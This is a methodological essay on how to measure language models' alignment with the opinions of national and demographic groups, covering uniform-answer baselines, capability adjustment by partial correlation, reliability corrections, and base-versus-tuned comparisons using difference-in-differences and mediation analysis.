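A model that knows little about a question can hedge by writing percentages close to an even split. Olmo 3 7B's estimates of American economic opinion, for example, were slightly worse than the uniform baseline. Hedging is harder to detect in default opinions, which have no right answer. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, GPT-3.5 scored slightly higher with Germany than with China. If Germans were more evenly divided on the questions than Chinese people, a model that hedged on all of them would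 also score higher with Germany. The uniform baseline's scores with the two countries would show how much of the gap could come from hedging.

Libovický tested whether models' answers to different questions are correlated, as people's are. He ran the World Values Survey many times on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, treating each run as one respondent, and combined the correlations between every pair of questions into one number. Random answers would put this number close to zero. It was about 1.66 for Americans. For the models, it was higher than that in six of the eight combinations of model and prompt, with a maximum of 3.33, and it was 0.90 and 1.52 in the other two.

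Most of these models were therefore too rigid rather than too random. The Mistral model that came closest to average American answers also had one of the most rigid patterns, at 2.80. Part of this rigidity may come from the method, because each run was a single conversation in which the model could see its earlier answers. Still, the results suggest that randomness alone can't explain these models' alignment scores.

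### Is the Western lean a product of the survey?

Many researchers place models on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which reduces ten survey questions to two dimensions, survival versus self-expression and traditional versus secular values. An influential 2024 study by Tao and colleagues placed OpenAI's models near English-speaking and Protestant European countries, and attributed this to the models' training data. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) repeated the exercise with twelve models, from Qwen2.5-1.5B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

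They calculated a noise-to-signal ratio for each model and question:

NSR = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_models

The first term is the standard deviation of a model's answers when the same prompt is repeated ten times. The second is the standard deviation over 30 prompts that differ in wording and tone. The denominator is the standard deviation of the twelve models' average answers. A ratio above 1 means a single answer can't reliably distinguish the model from the others.

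The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of the 117 cases where the models gave enough answers to calculate it. More capable models weren't always more reliable, as GPT-4o's ratio exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions, while the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B's never did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer on whether homosexuality is justifiable in 25 of 29 alternative prompts. Switching from a neutral prompt to a friendly or combative one also moved Mistral-7B's position by up to 2.4 units on the map, about as far as some countries are from each other.

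The models still leaned Western overall. With neutral prompts, all ten models that the researchers could place on the map were in its self-expression half. The other two had no position because they refused to answer some questions. The ten models' average position was only 0.39 units from the one Tao and colleagues had reported for OpenAI's models.

Nguyen and Ahmad attribute this lean more to the survey method than to the training data. They note that the three Qwen2.5 models, developed in China and trained on large amounts of Chinese text, were also on the self-expression side. AceGPT, which its developers tuned for Arabic, could not be placed because it refused to answer the question on national pride.

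Neither result rules out training data as the cause of the lean. AceGPT's refusal leaves its position unknown, and Qwen models also learn from a great deal of English text. Since all the prompts were in English, the study can't show whether the lean would persist in other languages.

The noise-to-signal ratio doesn't settle the question either, because it compares noise with the differences between models. If all the models had the same Western opinions, the denominator would be small and the ratio could exceed 1 even with little noise. The 49 cases are good evidence against ranking individual models from one answer, but they provide little evidence about a lean that all the models share. The reported positions are also averages over ten prompts, which reduces noise.

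### Checks for near-random answers

The simplest check is to calculate the uniform baseline's alignment with every group, using the same questions and measure as for the model. If the groups rank in the same order for both, the model's ranking may only reflect how evenly each group's answers are spread across the options. A cultural map needs the same check, because a model that picks every option equally often will average the middle of each scale, which also corresponds to a position on the map. If that position is in the self-expression half, guessing could contribute to the Western lean.

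Researchers should also vary the order of the options. For ordered scales, it is enough to reverse the scale in half of the samples, as Williams and colleagues did, which keeps neighbouring options together. Full shuffling suits unordered options better. When Santurkar and colleagues shuffled ordered options, alignment with the US population fell slightly for most models, perhaps because the human respondents had seen the options in order. The uniform baseline is still needed after averaging over orders, because averaging turns a preference for one letter into an even split, which looks like alignment with high-entropy groups.

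With enough groups, a regression can separate the effect of evenness from other resemblances. For each group g:

model's alignment with g = a + b × (baseline's alignment with g) + remainder

For a model that always answers uniformly, b is 1 and every remainder is zero. A large positive remainder means that the model resembles a group more than the evenness of the group's answers would predict. This analysis is possible with OpinionQA's 60 groups, but not with only two countries.

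Subtracting the baseline's gap from the model's would overcorrect. In the opening example, a model that answers 67.5/32.5 is equally far from both groups, but the subtraction would give it a lean of 0.25 towards B.

Entropy can serve as the covariate instead, but it ignores the order of the options. Suppose one group splits evenly between the first and last of four options, and another splits evenly between the first and second. Both have the same entropy, but the first group's Wasserstein distance from the uniform baseline is 0.5 steps and the second's is 1.0. The baseline's alignment score is therefore the better covariate when alignment is measured by Wasserstein distance. Either adjustment may also remove some real similarity, because a group such as moderates may divide evenly on many questions because of its views.

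Finally, a model should meet a minimum level of self-consistency, meaning that it gives the same stance when researchers repeat or reword a question. The test has to vary the order of the options, because a model that always picks "A" would otherwise appear perfectly consistent. Nguyen and Ahmad recommend dropping questions with a noise-to-signal ratio above 1, which would remove a median of four of the ten questions per model. The dropped questions would differ between models, so a fair comparison would have to use only the questions that remain for every model.

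If a model is meant to reproduce the disagreements within a population, its individual answers should vary, and only the overall share of each answer needs to be consistent. Libovický needed about 100 samples to get stable average answers and several hundred to get stable distributions, but most of the earlier studies he reviewed used one to ten.

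## How is capability removed statistically, and when does the adjustment mislead?

Guessing is only one way capability can affect alignment scores. A more general approach is to compare many models and estimate how far capability can account for the pattern in their scores.

Take an invented study of 12 tuned models. The researcher measures each model's capability and its alignment gap between the United States and Pakistan, and finds out what share of its preference data came from American raters. The three quantities are related:

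| Pair of quantities | Correlation |
|---|---|
| American feedback and gap | 0.60 |
| American feedback and capability | 0.70 |
| Capability and gap | 0.65 |

Models with more American feedback lean further towards the United States. But they are also more capable, and more capable models have larger gaps, perhaps because general capability helps with some countries more than others, as Ziems and colleagues found. The researcher therefore wants to know whether American feedback and the gap are still related among models of equal capability.

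### Two regressions and their residuals

Researchers usually remove capability with partial correlation. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) used it in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* to ask whether a model that does well on one unfamiliar test also does well on another. A model that has learned its task well tends to do better on both, so a plain correlation would be uninformative. They predicted each unfamiliar score from the model's score on familiar material, subtracted the prediction, and correlated what was left.

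In the invented study, the researcher first uses a regression to predict each model's gap from its capability. The residual is the actual gap minus the predicted one, so a positive residual means the model leans towards the United States more than predicted from its capability. A second regression predicts the share of American feedback from capability, which gives another set of residuals. The partial correlation is the correlation between the two sets.

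The residuals are easy to write down if all three quantities have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With F for feedback, G for the gap and C for capability, each regression slope is then just a correlation:

residual of F = F − r_FC × C

residual of G = G − r_GC × C

For example, a model whose capability is one standard deviation above average should have a gap 0.65 standard deviations above average. If its gap is actually 1.00 above average, its residual is 0.35.

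Multiplying the two residuals together and averaging over the models gives their covariance, r_FG − r_FC × r_GC. Their variances are 1 − r_FC² and 1 − r_GC². Dividing the covariance by the square root of the product of the variances gives a formula that needs only the three original correlations:

partial correlation = (r_FG − r_FC × r_GC) / √((1 − r_FC²)(1 − r_GC²))

= (0.60 − 0.70 × 0.65) / √((1 − 0.49)(1 − 0.4225))

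= 0.145 / 0.543 ≈ 0.27

Before the adjustment, American feedback accounts for 36% of the variation in the gap (0.60 squared). After the adjustment, American feedback accounts for 7% of the variation that capability leaves unexplained.

### One capability score from many benchmarks

The adjustment needs a number for each model's capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) extracted one from 12 benchmarks, including MMLU (knowledge of many subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics) and HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending for a passage). It put the scores in a grid with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then rescaled each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 so that the benchmarks with the most widely spread scores wouldn't dominate the result.

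They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most between models:

capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here z is a model's rescaled score on a benchmark and w is that benchmark's weight. The squared weights sum to 1, so if all 12 weights were equal, each would be about 0.29, and a model one standard deviation above average on every benchmark would score about 3.5. Among the tuned models that Ren and colleagues list as examples, Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, Llama-3 8B scored 1.10 and Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

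This single score captured 70.8% of the variation in the benchmark results of 26 tuned models, and 78.3% for 27 base models. The first figure is about what one would expect from benchmarks that moderately agree. If every pair of b benchmarks has the same correlation r, the first component's share is:

(1 + (b − 1) × r) / b

Ren and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.675 between capability benchmarks for tuned models. With 12 benchmarks, the formula gives 70%. The remaining 30% is noise and real abilities that don't rise and fall with the rest.

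To find out which safety benchmarks mostly measure capability, Ren and colleagues correlated each one with the capability score, using models' ranks instead of their raw scores. They didn't compute partial correlations. A test of whether models recognise ethical norms had a correlation of 0.82. Tests of behaviour had negative correlations, about −0.50 for behaving ethically in text adventure games and −0.67 for not simply repeating a user's preferred answer.

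Something similar may hold for opinion surveys, where predicting a group's answers takes knowledge, while a model's default opinions are closer to a tendency. But a benchmark's label is not a reliable guide to how its scores relate to capability. Two parts of BBQ, a social bias benchmark, had correlations with capability of −0.37 and 0.77, and they differ in whether the questions contain enough information to answer them. Researchers should therefore measure how alignment scores relate to capability on their own survey questions before adjusting the scores.

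### Few models

Twelve models are too few to say much about a partial correlation of 0.27. The interval comes from Fisher's transformation, as it did for SimBench's correlations, except that each variable the researcher adjusts for costs one more observation. With n models and k such variables:

standard error = 1 / √(n − k − 3) = 1 / √8 ≈ 0.354

The same steps then give a 95% interval from −0.40 to 0.75. So among equally capable models, American feedback could have a strong positive relationship with the gap, a moderately negative one, or none.

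The unadjusted correlation of 0.60 has an interval from 0.04 to 0.87, which just excludes zero. The loss of significance after adjustment does not show that capability explains the effect of feedback, because the two intervals overlap from 0.04 to 0.75 and the adjusted one includes 0.60. It would take about 56 models for the interval around an estimate of 0.27 to exclude zero.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compares models' safety benchmark scores with their behavior on separate tasks, adjusting for capability as measured by a combined score on MMLU and the science test GPQA. Across 20 models, capability had a correlation of 0.60 with success on retail tasks. After the adjustment, none of the safety scores correlated significantly with success, and the largest correlation was −0.23. With 20 models, however, the interval around −0.23 runs from about −0.62 to 0.25, so a substantial relationship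 is still possible.

To tell whether one partial correlation is larger than another, a researcher needs an interval for the difference. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) computes such intervals for pairs of models, adjusting for the pair's level of capability and the difference in capability between its two models. The interval accounts for the fact that both coefficients come from the same models and so share some of their error. Twelve models form 66 pairs, but the pairs add little new information because each model appears in 11 of them.

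### Related models

The interval from −0.40 to 0.75 also assumes that the 12 models are independent, which they rarely are. If four developers each made three of the models and used the same raters for all three, the share of American feedback would have only four different values. If the researcher then averaged each developer's models, n − k − 3 would be 4 − 1 − 3 = 0, and the formula would give no interval.

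A less drastic option is to estimate how many independent models the 12 are equivalent to. When every model from a developer has the same feedback share, a common approximation is to divide the number of models by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of models per developer and ρ is the correlation between their residual gaps. With three models per developer and ρ at 0.5, the 12 models count as about six. The interval then runs from −0.80 to 0.93, which is almost the whole possible range.

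Models can also be related in ways other than sharing raters. Google trained the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models to imitate a more capable teacher model, so they may have inherited some of the teacher's leanings along with its skills.

Testing the same models in more languages adds scores much faster than it adds independent evidence. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a test of safety and cultural sensitivity, covered ten models in ten languages, giving 100 combinations. Accuracy on general-knowledge questions correlated at 0.84 with one of the benchmark's two main scores. When the researchers subtracted each model's and each language's average, that correlation fell to 0.23. The correlation with the other score went from −0.47 to −0.03.

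Most of the original correlation therefore arose because some models or languages did better on both measures, and there were only ten of each. Subtracting averages removes every stable difference between models, whether or not capability caused it, so it can't help explain why one model leans towards the United States more than another.

A pooled estimate can also hide opposite relationships. Boglioni and colleagues calculated partial correlations separately for each model, using scores saved at many points during fine-tuning, which held the model's size and original training fixed. The partial correlation between the same two tests could be positive for one model and negative for another, with no clear trend by size. If the effect of American feedback varied as much between developers, 0.27 might not describe any of them.

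### A noisy capability score

Any capability score contains some error, because a benchmark has a limited number of questions and results depend on the prompt. The score's reliability is the share of its variation that comes from real differences in capability. If the reliability is 0.8, 20% of the variation is noise.

Noise makes the score's correlations with other quantities too small, so the adjustment removes too little. Some of capability's influence stays in both sets of residuals and makes them look related. Dividing each of capability's correlations by the square root of the reliability corrects for this:

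0.70 / √0.8 ≈ 0.783

0.65 / √0.8 ≈ 0.727

(0.60 − 0.783 × 0.727) / √((1 − 0.613)(1 − 0.528)) ≈ 0.07

A modest amount of noise in the capability score could thus account for most of the apparent effect of American feedback.

The average correlation of 0.675 between benchmarks gives a rough idea of how reliable real scores are. If the thing that benchmarks have in common is capability, and everything else is noise, then the reliability of a score built from b benchmarks is:

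b × r / (1 + (b − 1) × r)

The table applies the correction to the same three correlations, supposing that the researcher had found them with different capability scores.

| Capability score built from | Reliability | Corrected partial correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect measure | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| Twelve benchmarks | 0.96 | 0.24 |
| Two benchmarks | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| One benchmark | 0.68 | −0.23 |

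With a single benchmark, the corrected value even changes sign, which is a good reason to combine several, as Ren and colleagues did. But the corrected values are less precise than they look, because they depend on an estimated reliability and on correlations from only 12 models.

### An unsuitable capability score

A capability score can be reliable and still measure the wrong abilities. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a capability index based on many benchmarks. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi reports that GPT-6.2 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.2 on this index but scored 37.6% to Fable 5.2's 9.3% on one part of GDPx, a separate benchmark. Much of the gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks, in which GPT-6.2 Astra asked for permission before acting and did not leak personal data.

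If a researcher adjusted for the index, the regression would predict the same alignment gap for both models. Any difference between their actual gaps would stay in the residuals, and the researcher might attribute it to feedback data when it came from a skill or habit that the index doesn't capture.

A single index number can also hide differences between subjects. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts GPT-6 Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index, but behind it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. Reported overall scores also vary. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Fable 5.1 at 166, two points higher than Lee does, and that difference is as large as GPT-6 Astra's overall lead in Lee's comparison.

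High index scores don't guarantee good practical work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, but on average their output met only 65% of the requirements for a human employee's work. In a later round that included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, none of the six models met the standard for employees, not even the two at the top of the index (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). However, these tasks would be a poor control in a study of survey answers, which depend more on reading comprehension and knowledge of people than on graphic design.

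The choice of benchmark can decide the result. In SimBench, a broad knowledge test was much more closely related to predicting people's answers than competition mathematics was. Suppose the researcher in the invented study adjusted for a mathematics score that had a correlation of only 0.30 with both American feedback and the gap. The partial correlation would be:

(0.60 − 0.30 × 0.30) / (1 − 0.30²) ≈ 0.56

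The adjusted value is almost the same as the unadjusted 0.60. The researcher could report that the effect remained after controlling for capability, even though the control had removed very little of the relevant capability.

Adjustment can also mislead when the benchmark is too closely related to the outcome. If a general-knowledge test has many questions about American law and history, adjusting for it removes some of the effect of knowledge about the United States, which may have produced the gap. *XL-SafetyBench* used a version of MMLU with 250 questions that depend on culture and 250 that don't. A researcher could adjust for each half separately and see whether the results differ.

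### Curved relationships

Partial correlation assumes linear relationships, but the relationship between capability and an alignment gap could easily be curved. Weak models may have small gaps because they guess. Somewhat better models may learn about American opinion first, which widens the gap. The best models may then learn about Pakistani opinion too, which narrows it.

In an extreme case, five models have capability scores of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and both their gaps and their shares of American feedback are 0, 3, 4, 3 and 0. Capability completely determines both, but a straight line fitted to either one against capability is flat. The adjustment therefore removes nothing, and the partial correlation between feedback and the gap is 1.

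Using ranks instead of raw scores, as *Safety, or Just Capability?* does, handles a relationship that keeps rising but levels off, but not one that rises and then falls. In that case, the researcher can add the square of capability to both regressions or fit a flexible curve. Boglioni and colleagues found that choosing a flexible curve over a straight line made little difference to their results, but they had many measurements from each training run. With 12 models, a very flexible curve will fit noise, so it is better to add one squared term and plot the residuals against capability.

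### Adjusting away part of the effect

Whether to adjust for capability depends on whether it is a confounder or a mediator. It is a confounder if developers with more money build more capable models and also hire more American raters. It is a mediator if the raters' feedback makes models more capable, for example by teaching them to follow a survey question's instructions.

The correlations are the same in both cases. A regression of the gap on feedback and capability, with all three in standard deviations, splits the original 0.60 into two parts:

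direct part = (0.60 − 0.70 × 0.65) / (1 − 0.70²) ≈ 0.28

part through capability = 0.60 − 0.28 = 0.32

If capability is a confounder and nothing else interferes, the effect of feedback is 0.28 and the other 0.32 is spurious. If capability is a mediator, the total effect is 0.60, and 0.28 is the part that doesn't work through capability. These three numbers alone can't show which interpretation is right.

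Rater feedback during tuning can't affect how capable the base model already was, so adjusting for the base model's benchmark scores removes earlier differences in capability and leaves in place any that tuning caused. This requires access to the base models, which developers of commercial models often don't provide.

Adjusting for a mediator can also create a new bias. Suppose that training on more English text makes models more capable and also moves them closer to American opinion. Among tuned models with the same benchmark score, those with little American feedback must have become capable in some other way, often by training on more English text. They will therefore lean towards the United States, which will make American feedback seem to matter less than it does, so even the direct part of 0.28 may be wrong.

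### Adjusting levels and adjusting gaps

Ren and colleagues doubt that adjusting for capability works well as a norm, because later researchers often ignore it. They prefer measures that exclude capability by design. Their example is calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, also rewards accuracy, and its correlation with accuracy across tuned language models was 0.955. The correlation was only 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone.

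The alignment gap is a partial example of such a measure, since subtraction removes whatever capability adds equally to a model's alignment with both groups. Adjustment is needed for the unequal part, and it can easily miss it. Let each model's alignment level with group g depend on capability through a slope b:

level with group g = a_g + b_g × capability + residual

The gap between groups 1 and 2 then depends on capability only through the difference between the slopes:

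gap = (a₁ − a₂) + (b₁ − b₂) × capability + difference between residuals

Suppose one extra unit of capability raises alignment with Americans by 0.04 and with Pakistanis by 0.01. A single regression on all the levels, with one slope for capability, will give the average, 0.025. The table shows the result for a model that is two units more capable than average and otherwise typical.

| Alignment | United States | Pakistan | Gap |
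|---|---|---|---|
| Average model | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| More capable model, unadjusted | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| Adjusted with one shared slope | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.11 |
| Adjusted with a slope for each group | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 |

The shared slope lowers both levels by 0.05 and leaves the gap unchanged. It would be true to say that the study controlled for capability, but its gaps would be unadjusted. Fitting a separate slope for each group removes the extra gap. Regressing the gap itself on capability also removes it and is simpler.

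Partial correlations with the levels are also a poor substitute for a partial correlation with the gap. American feedback could slightly raise a model's alignment with the United States and slightly lower its alignment with Pakistan. Each effect might be too weak to detect, even if the difference between them is clear.

Gaps have a disadvantage, however. Two levels from the same model usually rise and fall together, so subtracting one from the other removes much of the real variation and keeps the noise. If both levels have the same spread and reliability, and r is the correlation between them:

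reliability of the gap = (reliability of the levels − r) / (1 − r)

If two levels each have a reliability of 0.95 and correlate at 0.80, the gap between them has a reliability of only 0.75. This noise biases the partial correlation in the opposite direction from noise in the capability score. In the invented study, correcting for noise in the gap alone would raise the partial correlation from 0.27 to 0.35. Also correcting for a capability score with a reliability of 0.8 would lower it to 0.11. Using more questions, and more rewordings of each, would make the gaps more reliable.

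Another approach is to compute a confidence interval for each model's gap between groups before comparing models. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (2024) does this for judgements of how offensive a text is. It subtracts a model's correlation with one demographic group from its correlation with another, and repeats the calculation on 1,000 random resamples of the data to get the interval. If the interval includes zero, there is no clear evidence that the model is closer to either group. An interval that excludes zero still doesn't show whether the model is closer to one group because of its views or because it understands that group better.

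No published study appears to have applied partial correlation to models' alignment with countries or demographic groups. The closest, *Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025), uses regression to adjust six tuned models' alignment levels for capability and self-consistency in several prompt languages. A separate regression estimates how much closer each model is to the United States than to the countries where the prompt language is native, but it has no term for capability. Six models would also be too few for the method described here, because a partial correlation across six independent models, adjusted for one variable, would have to exceed about 0.88 for its 95% interval to exclude zero.

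## What does comparing a base model with its tuned version hold fixed?

Unlike statistical adjustment, comparing a base model with a version tuned from it doesn't require many models or a good capability score. The two versions have the same architecture, number of parameters and pretraining data, so none of these can explain a difference between their answers. For example, an unusual amount of English text in the pretraining data would affect both versions.

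Most of the base model's knowledge and associations also carry over. Ryan and colleagues collected 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and ranked countries by the probability that each of nine models assigned them as answers. The rankings varied little between models built on the same base. But tuning is further training, so it can add or erode skills. All four fully tuned models in the paper did worse than their bases at answering questions about Bengali passages, by 0.8% to 12.7%.

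### What tuning changes

Tuned models follow instructions better, which is a gain in capability. They also keep to the answer format more reliably. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024), nearly all tuned models gave the valid answers significantly more total probability than their base models did. A suitable prompt can make this difference small. Hu and colleagues ended their SimBench prompts for base models with an open bracket, and even Qwen2.5-0.5B then put up to 98% of its probability on the answer letters.

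A tuned model may also refuse sensitive questions that its base model would answer. If the researcher drops the refused questions only from the tuned model's score, the two scores cover different questions. A fair comparison uses only questions that both models answered.

Tuning also changes the spread of answers. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compares 15 pairs of base and tuned models on choosing a number from 1 to 30, and every tuned model spread its choices less evenly than its base. In one pair, the base model's most likely choice was 17, with a probability of 0.178, while the tuned model chose 15 with a probability of 0.993.

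In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) gave models a distribution, such as A 70% of the time and B 30%, and asked them to draw from it 200 times. The table shows the average total variation distance between the models' draws and five such targets.

| Model | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
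| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The loss came with training on instructions, and further training alone doesn't necessarily cause it. Qwen2.5-Coder, which was trained from the same base on trillions of tokens of ordinary text and code, had a distance of 0.17.

Finally, tuning may change the model's opinions, which is usually what the researcher wants to measure. Any difference between the two versions' alignment scores reflects the combined effect of all these changes.

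### Difference-in-differences

Economists often face a similar problem. They want the effect of a policy, but other things change at the same time. Difference-in-differences compares the change in one group with the change in another, in the hope that everything else affected both equally. Here is an invented example with alignment scores:

| Alignment | United States | Jordan | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
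| Base model | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Tuned model | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| Change | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

Both levels rise, so someone looking only at Jordan might conclude that tuning moved the model towards Jordanian opinion. The difference-in-differences is:

(0.78 − 0.70) − (0.71 − 0.68) = 0.05

If better instruction following raised both scores by the same amount, its effect cancels out, and the remaining 0.05 reflects a change in opinions that favours the United States over Jordan. Ryan and colleagues make comparisons of this form. For example, they found that the US lead over Jordan was 0.3 percentage points for Llama 2 and 4.5 for its chat version, a difference-in-differences of 4.2 points.

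The method doesn't reveal how far opinions moved towards either country. All three rows below would produce the scores in the invented example.

| Gain in both scores from instruction following | Effect of changed opinions on US score | Effect of changed opinions on Jordan score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | +0.08 | +0.03 |
| 0.03 | +0.05 | 0.00 |
| 0.06 | +0.02 | −0.03 |

Economists usually apply this method when a policy affects only one of the groups, so the other group shows what would have happened without the policy. Tuning affects the model's scores with both countries, so neither score shows what would have happened without tuning.

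### When the equal-gain assumption fails

Economists call the key assumption parallel trends. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) defines it as the assumption that the two groups' average outcomes would have changed by the same amount without the treatment. For a tuned model, it means that all changes other than those in opinions, including better instruction following, would have raised both alignment scores equally.

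Suppose instead that better instruction following raised the US score by 0.07 and the Jordan score by 0.02, because the model already knew more about the issues in the American answers. Changed opinions would then account for 0.01 of the change in each score and none of the increase in the gap between them. Ryan and colleagues' word-guessing test with three English dialects showed unequal gains of this kind.

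A narrower spread of answers can also change the gap between the groups. In the earlier yes-or-no example, group A splits 55/45 and group B splits 80/20. If a base model answers 60/40 and its tuned version answers 90/10, the model's total variation distance from A rises from 0.05 to 0.35, while its distance from B falls from 0.20 to 0.10. The gap moves by 0.40 in B's favour, although both versions prefer yes.

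The loss of spread can differ between populations. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, gave models descriptions of real World Values Survey respondents in twelve countries and asked for each person's answer to six questions. The table shows the standard deviation of the models' answers divided by that of the human answers, so 1 is ideal.

| Version of Llama 3.1 70B | Five Western countries | Seven other countries |
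|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After preference optimization | 0.86 | 0.49 |

The base model exaggerated the spread equally in Western and non-Western countries. Supervised fine-tuning then reduced the spread by 0.40 in the Western countries and by 0.79 in the others. The share of exactly correct answers rose only from 50.3% to 51.2%, while the average Wasserstein distance from the human distributions grew from 0.52 to 0.71. Tuning therefore looks like a small benefit or a clear loss, depending on the measure.

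The models made these predictions on request. The base model received a plain text prompt while the tuned versions received a chat prompt, which may explain part of the change. The pattern also isn't universal, since the difference between the two groups of countries was small for Qwen 3.5 9B and the versions that Ziaei tuned from it.

Parallel trends can also hold on one scale and fail on another. For example, tuning might lower the Jensen–Shannon divergence on one question from 0.09 to 0.04 for the United States and from 0.16 to 0.11 for Jordan. On Ryan and colleagues' scale, one minus the divergence, both scores rise by 0.05 and the gap stays the same. On Durmus and colleagues' scale, one minus the square root of the divergence, the US score rises by 0.10 and the Jordan score by 0.07, so the gap grows by 0.03.

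*When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (Roth and Sant'Anna, 2020) proves that parallel trends holds on every such scale only under restrictive conditions. Essentially, part of the population must receive the treatment as if at random, and the distribution of outcomes for the rest must stay the same over time. There is no reason to expect alignment scores to meet these conditions, so researchers should check whether a change in the gap appears on more than one scale.

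A more direct test would tune the base model only on tasks with right answers, such as arithmetic and reformatting text. If the gap between the United States and Jordan still grew, instruction following would be a likely cause. Ryan and colleagues could not run such tests because they relied on models others had already tuned, which differ from their bases in many ways at once.

### SimBench's 13 pairs

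Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their tuned versions on SimBench, where models predict how a named population answered. They grouped the questions by the normalized entropy of the human answers and calculated the average gain from tuning in each group. Where people largely agreed, tuning improved the score by up to 40 points. The gain shrank as disagreement grew, with a correlation of −0.94. It reached zero at an entropy of about 0.8, and the base models did better on the most divided questions.

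The correlation is probably so strong partly because it uses averages, which hide the variation between individual questions. Hu and colleagues also ran a regression on about 208,000 combinations of models and questions, adjusting for the dataset and the model. It explained only 17% of the variation in total variation distance, but the pattern was the same. As entropy rose from 0.5 to 1, base models' distance from human answers fell by 0.12 and tuned models' distance rose by 0.05.

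Hu and colleagues explain this by the objectives used in training. Both can be written with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another but depends on their order:

D(p‖q) = Σ p log₂(p / q)

Suppose people split 50/50 and a model answers 99/1. The divergence is 2.33 with the people's distribution first, because the model gives almost no probability to an answer that half of them chose. It is only 0.92 with the model's distribution first. Pretraining minimises the divergence in the first order, with human text in place of the people's answers, so it strongly penalises a model for ruling out anything that people write. Reinforcement learning from human feedback minimises it in the second order, with a target that favours highly rated responses, so a model can concentrate on one good response and lose little by ignoring others.

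The change in training objective can't be the whole explanation. Supervised fine-tuning has the same kind of objective as pretraining, yet it caused most of the loss of spread in Ziaei's results. Mistral's tuned model also lost much of its ability to draw from a distribution, although its developers describe only supervised fine-tuning. The example responses used in fine-tuning may matter more than the objective, since they usually give one confident answer to each request.

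The base models' advantage on divided questions may also come from near-random answers, which are close to people's answers whenever people split evenly, as the census experiment showed. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B had an average distance of 0.328 from human answers on SimBench, compared with 0.348 for the uniform baseline. It could do well on divided questions even if its answers didn't reflect any information about where people disagree. The best base model, OLMo 2 32B, had a distance of 0.283, so near-random answers can't explain all of the base models' performance.

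The pattern is a problem for comparisons between groups, whatever its cause. If Jordanians agree with each other more than Americans do on a set of questions, tuning will tend to improve predictions more for Jordan than for the United States. Part of the change in the gap between the two countries would then reflect how much people within each country agree with each other.

### Dividing the effect of tuning in two

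Averaged over all questions, tuning raised SimBench scores by 4.72 points. Hu and colleagues used mediation analysis to estimate how much of this came through narrower answers. They fitted two regressions, where "tuned" is 1 for a tuned model and 0 for a base model:

entropy of model's answers = a × tuned + controls

score = c × tuned + b × entropy of model's answers + controls

The controls were the entropy of the human answers, the dataset and the model family. Tuning lowered the entropy of the models' answers by 0.11 (a), and each additional unit of entropy went with 15.60 more points (b). Multiplying the two gives the indirect effect, which was −1.74 before rounding. The direct effect, c, was +6.46:

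total effect = 6.46 − 1.74 = 4.72

Hu and colleagues conclude that tuning helps models follow instructions and adopt the described group's perspective, but makes them somewhat less accurate by narrowing their answers.

This interpretation depends on four assumptions listed in *Causal Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Post-treatment Confounding Variables*. Nothing unmeasured can affect (1) both tuning and entropy, (2) both tuning and the score, or (3) both entropy and the score, and (4) tuning cannot change anything else that affects both entropy and the score. Comparing base and tuned versions of the same models makes the first two assumptions plausible, but the last two are doubtful.

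*Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (Imai, Keele and Yamamoto, 2010) illustrates the problem with an experiment on political tolerance. Researchers randomly assigned each student a news report that framed a Ku Klux Klan rally as either a matter of free speech or a threat to public order. They wanted to know whether the report changed students' tolerance by changing their concern about public order. They could randomise the report but not the concern, and conservative students might differ from others in both concern and tolerance.

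Nobody randomises the entropy of a model's answers either. Size could affect both entropy and the score, and the controls include the model's family but not its size. Comprehension is harder to control for. A model that understands a question will give a narrow answer when people agree and a broad one when they don't, and both will improve its score. Tuning improves comprehension, so the fourth assumption fails. Imai and colleagues show that even with a measure of comprehension in the regressions, separating the two effects would require a further assumption.

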